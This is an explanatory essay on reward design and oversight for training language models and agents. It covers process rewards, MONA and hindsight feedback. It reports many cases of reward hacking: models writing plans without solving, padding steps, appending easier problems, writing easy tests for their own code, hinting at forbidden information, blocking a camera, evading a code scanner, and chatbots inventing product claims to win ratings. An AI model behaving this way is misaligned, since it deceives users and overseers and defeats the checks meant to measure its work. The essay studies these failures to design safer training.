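In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Under potential-based shaping, an agent can gain shaping reward on part of a loop, but it loses at least as much on the rest.

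Training can also lead language models to exploit similar loopholes. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human judgments of whether each step was correct, then used its scores to train other models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When the credit for a step was the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the main model had learned to write about how to solve problems without solving them, and its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

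Planning steps get high scores because they rarely contain an error. Suppose a reply has three planning steps scored 1 each, followed by two wrong calculations scored −1 each. The first planning step gets a credit of 3 − 2 = 1, so training makes the planning more likely and the calculations less likely.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and the steps after it get nothing. In the example, all three planning steps now get −1. Training stayed stable for over 200 updates. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on verified final answers and reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates.

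At update 270, the model began exploiting another loophole by replying "Thank you" or writing nothing. A reply with no mathematics has no wrong steps, so even its lowest step score is high. The scorer also has no information about whether more steps will follow, so it can't lower a reply's score for stopping early. Scoring a finished reply as if it might continue is the same mistake as leaving a potential in place at the end of a run.

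Using verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and gave the best average, 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on verified answers to all the problems. Most of that lead comes from one 40-question competition, but the mixture also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with two other starting models. But verified answers aren't a complete defence. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

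The number of steps offers another loophole. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a reward model that checks each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict, 1 or 0)

If two of ten steps are wrong, the share of correct steps is 80%, and adding ten trivial correct steps raises it to 90%. The model learned to pad its solutions this way. It solved one problem in 19 steps at one point in training and in 39 steps later, splitting simple additions into several steps.

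Another of their rewards divided the credit for each step by the number of steps. The model then put its whole solution into a single step, since one correct step earned 1 while each of ten correct steps earned 0.1. Cheng and colleagues also got single-step answers when they compared scores in a way that penalized replies with many steps. Rahman and colleagues saw both padding and single-step answers when the reward had no penalty to control the step count.

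Rahman and colleagues used a simpler reward, based only on the verdict. Training with it gave an average of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the true final answers. Checking the steps evidently made the verdict more useful, even though individual steps received no reward. On three of the benchmarks, training on verdicts that followed written step checks gave 41.1%, while training on verdicts without any step checks gave 33.5%.

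At first, the model also learned to exploit the verdict by adding an unrelated problem that it could solve to the end of its answer, which the reward model graded instead. Training rewards reached their maximum while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. They also tried rewarding agreement among 16 solutions, but this collapsed after 150 updates, when the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

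Their best result on the three benchmarks, 44.0%, came from using step checks to decide which steps the verdict's reward or penalty should apply to. This version didn't penalize correct steps in a failed solution or reward wrong steps in a successful one. But without a penalty for extra steps, it produced longer and longer solutions, and the reward model missed most of their errors.

### An agent that didn't finish

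Longer tasks give an agent more ways to appear productive without making progress. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers. One language model scored every turn. For the two most complex of the four task types, another determined part or all of the grade for the finished work. They compared training on the outcome alone with two versions that added the turn scores. One version kept the turn scores' weight at 0.5 throughout the 50 updates, while the other reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

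| | Before training | Outcome only | Turn scores, fixed weight | Turn scores, fading weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on the longest tasks | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per run | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Runs that hit a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent looked at more of the film and reasoned longer, which at first seemed to help. Later it kept gathering evidence and often reached its limit before delivering anything. The turn scores continued to rise while the outcomes got worse.

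The method compared each turn's score with those of other runs at the same turn, so an extra turn didn't automatically earn more credit. But a turn's process credit didn't depend on anything that came after it, so another careful look at the film could score well even if it used up the turns needed to finish. Only the outcome reward reflected the loss of those turns.

Fading out the turn scores kept much of the early benefit. The researchers chose the schedule after the fixed version went wrong, so a new task might need a different schedule. The gain was concentrated in the longest tasks, where runs averaged more than 60 turns under outcome-only training. Good and bad turns were more mixed within those runs, and an outcome reward gives every turn the same credit. On the three shorter kinds of task, the average was 0.568 with fading turn scores and 0.559 with the outcome reward alone.

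### Level and progress in a search

*Rewarding Progress*, from 2024, introduced *process advantage verifiers*, models trained to predict each step's advantage. One use for them is *beam search*, the kind of step-by-step search that Yu and colleagues tested. It keeps only the best few partial solutions after each round.

In an invented example, a program has room for two partial solutions.

| Next step | Value before | Value after | Change | Value after + change |
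|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, from solution P | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.56 |
| P2, from solution P | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Q1, from solution Q | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |

A search that uses only the level keeps P1 and P2, although both steps made matters worse, and drops Q just as it starts to improve. If the search also uses the change in level, it keeps Q1.

If the values are exact and only one continuation can be run, P1 is still the best choice. Counting progress can help because a search has further rounds, and two candidates kept from the same partial solution may share the same mistake. *Rewarding Progress* therefore uses progress only to guide the search and picks the final answer by estimated value.

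On competition mathematics, the method was 8–10% more accurate than using an outcome scorer to pick the best of many complete solutions. According to the paper's summary, it used 1.5 to 5 times less computation, but the results section gives 5 to 10 times less, depending on the model. For the middle-sized model, the method used about eight times less computation than a beam search that used value alone.

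### Why an agent's own advantages add nothing

Progress seems an obvious thing to reward in training as well, but the agent's own advantages are already part of ordinary outcome training. The common *policy gradient* methods change the model after each step in proportion to

credit × ∇ log π(a | h)

where π(a | h) is the probability of taking step a from prefix h, and ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the step more likely. A credit that is the same for every possible step has no effect on average. For a credit of V(h), the average over the steps is

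Σ π(a | h) · V(h) · ∇ log π(a | h) = V(h) · ∇ Σ π(a | h) = V(h) · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. With outcome rewards, the average credit for a step is Q, which equals A + V. The V part has no effect, so the model is already learning from A. Adding αA to the credit gives (1 + α)A, which is the same update with a larger step size. Better estimates of the advantage can still make the updates less noisy.

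By the same algebra, if the credit for a step includes all later shaping rewards, those rewards add up to −Φ(h), which is the same whichever step comes next. Shaping therefore leaves the average update unchanged. It can have more effect in methods that learn value estimates or look only a few steps ahead.

*Rewarding Progress* gets new information by measuring the change under a different policy, called the *prover*:

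credit = Q for the agent + α × (advantage for the prover)

Each step gets only its own prover advantage, not those of later steps. If the later ones were included, the total would be the outcome minus the prover's value at h, and the prover would again make no difference on average. But crediting steps one at a time gives up the guarantee that comes with shaping, because a step can get a bonus when the prover would make good use of it, even if the agent wouldn't.

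### Choosing a prover

A prover is useful only if its advantages distinguish the agent's good steps from its bad ones. If the prover is so strong that it succeeds from almost anywhere, or so weak that it almost always fails, its advantages are all close to zero. Rewarding the *values* of a strong prover is even worse. Agents trained that way learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve the problem afterward.

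The steps that help the prover must also be broadly the same ones that help the agent. The paper proves that the guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the agent's possible steps, and shrinks the more those advantages conflict with the agent's own.

A simple way to get a prover is to give the agent K attempts and count a success if any of them works. As with hard labels, the prover's chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the agent's chance on a single attempt. This rises with p, so the prover never ranks two steps in the opposite order from the agent. The table gives the prover's advantage for a step that raises the agent's chance of success.

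| Agent's chance before and after the step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Harder problems need a larger K, while on easy problems the agent itself best distinguishes between the steps. In beam searches with the smallest model, K = 4 did better than K = 2 or K = 32.

A weaker model can also be a good prover for a stronger one. In the search experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model itself. In training, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter agents, although both soon overtook it.

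Progress rewards raised the accuracy of the two agents by 11 and 15 percentage points. This was over 7 points more than outcome rewards did, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. An outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution, while a progress reward still encourages the steps that helped, so the agent keeps trying them. Progress rewards also avoided a loss of variety seen in the smaller agent after outcome-only training, when it was less likely than before to solve a problem at least once in 64 or more attempts.

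### Training a scorer to get the changes right

A scorer with small errors in its values can have large errors in the changes from one step to the next. Suppose one scorer is always 0.1 too high, and another alternates between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. Their values are equally inaccurate, but the first scorer gets every change right, while the second gets every change wrong by 0.2.

AgentPRM, the scorer that Xi and colleagues built for agents, trains on both kinds of error:

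loss = ½ (error in value)² + β (error in change)²

With β = 1, as in the experiments, the second scorer has an extra loss of 0.04 per step and the first has none. The labels come from temporal-difference learning on complete runs.

The table shows the results of beam searches with a 3-billion-parameter agent. Each search kept eight partial runs and tried eight next steps from each. The figures are success rates in percent, except for BabyAI, where they are average rewards multiplied by 100.

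| Task | Outcome scorer | Value-only scorer | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (making items in a text game) | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

Each benchmark had only about 100 tasks, so the difference between the last two columns means little for BabyAI, but it is large for WebShop. Widening the WebShop search from four to eight made the value-only scorer's results worse and AgentPRM's better. The two scorers also used different labels, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of the second term in the loss. In a separate test, removing that term lowered performance in beam search and in choosing among complete runs.

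Xi and colleagues found that labels from sampled continuations used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens as AgentPRM and produced worse scorers. But the sampled labels were hard labels, which make poor forecasts, so that choice may explain part of AgentPRM's lead.

AgentPRM gave steadier learning and better final results than the other scorers when used as a training reward on BabyAI and TextCraft. It has no separate prover and estimates values for the agent that produced the runs it was trained on. The gain is therefore more likely to come from accurate scores than from the kind of new information a prover adds.

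### When partial credit slows learning

Partial credit can also go to finished work, for example when a program passes half its tests. This makes rewards less sparse, but it can hold an agent at the halfway point. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why with a simplified model of training. Each possible output has a score, and the probabilities depend on the scores. Training changes each score at the rate

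(probability of the output) × (its reward − the average reward)

so an output that the model already produces often gets a stronger push than a rare one. Suppose a fully correct output has a 1% chance and a half-correct one has a 30% chance. The other 69% is spread over many different wrong outputs that earn nothing. The average reward is 0.16 if the half-correct output earns 0.5, and 0.01 if it earns nothing.

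| Output | Push with partial credit | Push without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.008 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.010 |
| Half correct | 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102 | 0.30 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.003 |

With partial credit, the half-correct output's score grows about twelve times as fast. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the fully correct output at first becomes even rarer. Once the model gives the half-correct output almost every time, training barely changes it. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the correct output is rare enough at the start. The model would therefore learn faster from a grader that wrongly gives the half-correct output no credit than from an accurate one.

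The proof treats outputs as unrelated. If the half-correct and correct outputs have a lot in common, learning one can help with the other, and the delay may disappear.

The researchers also tested partial credit on a real language model. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward paid 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other paid 1 only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. But in some cases with one easy and one hard constraint, the model quickly learned both with partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

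With all-or-nothing rewards, a model needs some successes to learn from. If training compares eight attempts at each task and each attempt has a 1% chance of full success, about 8% of the groups contain a success. If the chance is 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand does, and the model learns almost nothing. Partial credit may then be the only way to get training started. Fading it out later, as Zhao and colleagues did with their turn scores, could keep the model from learning to collect partial credit without finishing the task.

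A scorer's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured how much the language models improved. The share of pairs that a reward model ranked correctly only weakly predicted the improvement. A measure that excluded probably harmless errors was usually a better predictor, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4. Someone choosing a reward model still has to try it in a short training run.

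In the bug-fix example, a reward of 0.1 for each checklist item completed by the end of a run would give 0.8 to a finished version of attempt A that fails the tests. An agent that often produces such fixes could keep producing them instead of learning to pass the tests. The designer can instead use the checklist as a potential, adding 0.1 to the reward when the agent completes an item and subtracting the sum of these additions when the run ends. A fix that fails the tests then gets a total reward of 0, and one that passes gets 1, regardless of how many checklist items the agent completed.

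## Whether later outcomes should correct the score

Suppose the coding agent proposes rewriting a module that seems unrelated to the bug. The evaluator gives the step a low score, but the agent takes it anyway, and it fixes the bug. Trial continuations, temporal-difference learning and classifiers trained on past runs would all now give steps like this a higher score, because they estimate expected final value from what happened later. The alternative is an *overseer*, an evaluator who judges each step in advance and doesn't revise the score based on what happens next.

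The best argument for learning from outcomes is that they can reveal things no overseer foresaw. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant, so an overseer scoring moves in advance would have marked it down.

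The argument against correcting the score with later outcomes is that an agent can influence how its work is measured. For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. The overseer can check that the tests are correct, but not whether they cover everything that matters.

| First step | Reward for the tests | Reward for passing them | Total | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
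| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Easy tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 30% |

An agent that learns from the total will write easy tests, and an evaluator that learns from it will value those tests highly. That value will be an accurate forecast because runs that begin with easy tests do end with high rewards, so more outcomes of the same kind would only confirm it.

### Judging steps in advance

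Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. *Approval directed agents*, a version of the proposal on the explanatory essay site Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. If Hugh rates actions by how useful he expects them to be, his rating is an estimate of the action value Q, made before anyone has seen the consequences.

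Christiano accepts that Arthur may not perform as well as possible, because some actions have consequences that Hugh would welcome but can't anticipate. In chess, for instance, the move Hugh rates highest may not be the one most likely to win.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from the research organization Ought, draws on Christiano's ideas. It describes a range of systems, from those whose designers break a task into steps that people can understand and supervise each step directly, to those whose designers adjust the whole system to improve its final results. The James Webb Space Telescope illustrates the first approach. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, even though they couldn't launch a hundred copies and count how many worked.

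Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervising the process rather than the outcome. First, some tasks have no usable outcomes. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast about a vaccine's long-term effects, but a person can judge the reasoning behind it today. Second, capable systems will eventually hack their rewards, for example by tampering with sensors.

The essay also predicts strong pressure to use outcomes anyway, because adjusting all the parts of a system together nearly always improves whichever final measure the designers chose. But the parts then stop having roles that people can understand separately. Ought hoped that a process-based system could resist this if one component reviewed proposed changes and rejected those that blurred the roles. A reader replied that the system's owners would have little reason to include such a component.

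Later outcomes can still affect the scores when each step is scored separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards of later steps, so the agent learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, like the easy tests in the example.

### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose removing the later rewards from the calculation. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), makes the training short-sighted and leaves the foresight to the overseer. In a given position h, the two kinds of training favour the step a that maximizes

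ordinary training: r(h, a) + E[ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

MONA: r(h, a) + approval(h, a)

Here r(h, a) is the immediate reward for the step, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps, and γ is the discount for delay. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step helps the rest of the work.

Suppose the overseer in the test-writing example suspects that thorough tests are better and gives them an approval of 0.3, and gives easy tests 0. Under MONA, thorough tests earn 1.3 and easy ones 1.0. If the designer instead adds the approval to ordinary training, thorough tests earn 1.9 in total and easy ones still earn more, at 2.0. If the overseer notices no difference, both kinds of tests earn 1.0 under MONA, so the reward favours neither.

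Approval is a form of reward shaping, but unlike potential-based shaping, it is meant to change which policy is best. It is similar in form to Knox and colleagues' advice to take the step with the highest learned advantage.

Short-sighted training can still produce good long-term plans. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value an expert would get from the next position, a MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. The agent chooses the best next step on the assumption that the expert will take over afterward. If the expert would normally take a step with an action value of 0.5 and another step has a value of 0.7, the agent takes the step with the higher value. If approval equals the exact values for the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. But the policy is best only according to the reward function as written. In the test-writing example, an overseer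 who forecast future reward exactly would approve of easy tests, so the method's safety depends on an overseer who forecasts something closer to what people want.

### The theorem on incentives

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between the two kinds of training as a theorem about *control incentives*. The theorem uses a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects. When choosing a step, the agent has a control incentive over an event if a path of arrows leads from the step, through that event, to a reward that counts in the choice.

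In ordinary training, a step affects the resulting state and, through it, every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. According to the theorem, the agent then has an incentive to control these two and the state immediately after the step, but no later state or reward. It therefore no longer has an incentive to write easy tests so that it can pass them later.

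The same diagram shows why approval must not depend on observed consequences. If the overseer waits to see what happens before scoring the step, a path runs from the step through later events to the approval. The agent can again gain by controlling those events, even though training still counts only one step.

Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a model can learn to plan ahead without being rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo that short-sighted training might produce a model that pursues its own goals within a task. An agent may also need to think far ahead to predict which steps a far-sighted overseer will approve.

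### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment resembles the invented example. The agent, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a short Python problem and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the same model then scored each test. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The scores did not measure how much of the problem the tests covered. In the second step, the agent wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for length.

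The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Under ordinary training, an agent could therefore gain as much by writing easier tests that raised the pass rate by 10 percentage points as by earning a perfect score for test quality.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary training and ten with MONA. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted toward the choice of tests. The agents given ordinary training learned to write correct but overly simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the full problem. They earned more reward than the MONA agents but did worse on the ten to twenty hidden tests for each problem. The MONA agents also tried easy tests during training but didn't learn to rely on them.

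The researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at these problems that it had little room to improve. This artificial instruction may have affected what the agents tried. In another two-step experiment, an agent had to rewrite a document without a certain piece of information and then make a decision based on the rewritten text. Ordinary training taught the agent to hint at the missing information, but MONA did not.

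### Blocks and a camera

A third set of experiments used a small grid with a hole and movable boxes. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so the agent was supposed to score only once, but it could score twice by blocking the camera's view with a box. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, the totals are 0.90 and 1.70.

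Farquhar and colleagues computed the agents' policies directly in the main version of this experiment, without a neural network. Approval came from the values of a policy that behaved as intended. They varied the *horizon*, which is how many steps of future reward counted in each choice. With a horizon of one, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera.

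They then added random errors to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. But even with large errors, the agent performed well without blocking the camera over a range of horizons. This is encouraging for overseers, whose forecasts will never be exact. Finding that range is difficult, though, because a designer who lengthens the horizon to improve performance must recognize reward hacking to know when to stop, and MONA is intended for cases where people can't recognize it.

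The researchers also trained neural networks on the same task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from their published data.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath then replaced the exact approval with learned approval. One small classifier predicted the probability that a run would end in the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of hacking, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

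This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. Most settings had only one training run. The classifiers also needed examples labeled as hacking, so someone had to be able to recognize hacking.

### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes. In the document task, a frozen model read the rewritten text and made the decision, and the result of that decision replaced the overseer's judgment as the approval for the rewriting step. The agent still trained on one step at a time and had no later version of itself to cooperate with. It nevertheless learned to convey the forbidden information through the tone of the text, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly.

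This trial is a Monte Carlo estimate with a single continuation. Such estimates are a sound way to choose among attempts A, B and C. As a training reward, however, they would teach the agent to leave its work in whatever state scores highest on the final test, including by means the test's designer never intended.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval that fall between relying purely on judgment and relying purely on outcomes. They list them in roughly decreasing order of safety.

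| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer finished the work | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Misses benefits the overseer can't foresee |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | May foresee that a hack will succeed and favour it for that reason |
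| The overseer finishes the work, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the work in a simulator | Much the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the work for real | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, since judging a plan is usually easier than making one. With the third, a better forecast can be less safe, because people betting on the final reward have no reason to care whether the agent earned it honestly.

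### The limits of approval

MONA does not prevent deception that takes only a single step. A chatbot can still flatter the person rating its reply, because it receives the reward in the same step as the flattery. The test-writing agent could also have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw some agents do this, but the penalty for long code left them with no net gain in reward.

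The MONA paper advises making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a coding agent, that might be one edit with an explanation of its purpose. Smaller steps are easier to check, but they make it harder to see where the work is going, and a series of steps that each look harmless could do damage together. An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to plan such a series but could still produce one by accident. MONA also might not have helped the film-trailer agent in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns. Under MONA, an earlier step gets no reward for later padding, but an overseer who approves of every additional check could still keep an agent checking forever.

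The other drawback is that a MONA agent can miss good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it would be unlikely to find AlphaGo's Move 37. In Go this would be purely a loss, because the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins really is good. In most other work, a surprising strategy that gets a high reward may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

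Critics of process-based supervision expect a much larger loss of ability. Suppose that after forty steps of investigation, the coding agent proposes reading a particular library's release notes. This may be what the work needs, but to an overseer who hasn't followed the investigation, it looks like any of a hundred other reasonable proposals. Training rewards the proposal that looks best to the overseer, which may not be the one that advances the work. The overseer might have to repeat much of the investigation to tell the difference.

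Gathering information is especially hard to reward in advance. Whether a question is useful depends on what the agent doesn't know, which the overseer can't observe directly. An agent that says "I'm not sure which version is installed, so I'll check" sounds careful even if it already knows the answer. Training could therefore produce agents that ask questions to impress the overseer.

The overseer can partly answer this objection by reading the record, asking the agent to explain the step and taking days over a judgment, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. An overseer who also saw the immediate result of a step, such as the page that opens after a click, would catch simple mistakes while keeping distant consequences out of the score. But the objection is strongest for long projects, and the language-model experiments with MONA had only two steps.

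Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still notice reward hacking in those systems and correct it before it caused catastrophic harm, so developers should try better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Ordinary training against such a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. If a scanner penalizes an agent for sending out malicious code, for example, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner doesn't recognize it. They thought MONA might become necessary once developers could no longer detect or correct important kinds of hacking.

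### Feedback after the consequences

An agent can also manipulate an overseer's forecast. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise customers. A customer who wants an 8K television is pleased to hear that two models have that resolution and gives the chatbot a high rating. The customer would rate it much lower after getting the television home and finding that the chatbot had made up the claim.

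They define two values, where U is how well things turn out for the customer:

foresight value = E[ U | the customer's beliefs after the conversation ]

hindsight value = E[ U | a simulator's beliefs, which the conversation can't change ]

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by helping the customer make a better choice. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the customer's decision and its consequences, and show both to the evaluator before collecting the rating. The simulator's predictions of the consequences may be wrong, but the chatbot can't skew them in its own favour as long as the simulator makes them without reading the conversation.

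In the shopping task, each customer had a requirement and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8. When chatbots trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell, eventually below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and the score.

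Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, and half the participants used each one. Participants rated their chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought something had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
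| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so they couldn't be used to tell which chatbot was misleading people. The other three differences are large and highly statistically significant. Training only on the shopping task also affected honesty on other tasks. On a benchmark for invented facts, the original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.50.

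The study has some gaps. A language model played the customers during training, so the 200 people tested only the results of that training. People who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so that rating would not have penalized a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues also warn that simulating one consequence may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold in many stages.

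### Outcomes the agent can't influence

Farquhar and colleagues respond that using hindsight addresses flattery, a single-step problem, but risks the multi-step problems that MONA is designed to prevent. They recommend judging work before its outcome is known and dealing with flattery by other means, such as giving overseers better tools. Each side's experiments support its own method, but the experiments differ in what the agent could influence.

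Later outcomes can safely correct a score to the extent that the agent can't affect how they are measured. The chatbot could not change whether a television had 8K resolution, and the simulator was not supposed to read its claims. But the test-writing agent wrote the tests that measured its code, and the agent in the document task learned to influence the frozen model that read its text. Preventing such influence is harder in long tasks, where an agent has many opportunities to change the files, people or instruments that the final measurement depends on.

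Overseers can also learn from outcomes without using them directly to score the agent. Go players came to understand Move 37 after the game, and an overseer who had studied it could approve a similar move next time. This is slower than ordinary training, and it works only for strategies that people can understand after seeing them succeed. Some of the risk of training on outcomes also remains, because an overseer who studies successful runs may learn to admire a well-disguised hack. Another compromise, which Ought's essay suggests for business decisions, is to use predicted long-term results only to choose among actions that look about equally good in advance.

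For the bug fix, whether the outcome should correct the score depends on who controls the tests. If the agent cannot change the project's tests and they cover the bug well, a successful fix is good evidence that rewriting the unrelated-looking module was worthwhile, and the evaluator can raise the score for similar steps. If the agent writes the tests itself, an overseer should score them before the code exists and should not change that score based on whether the code passes.
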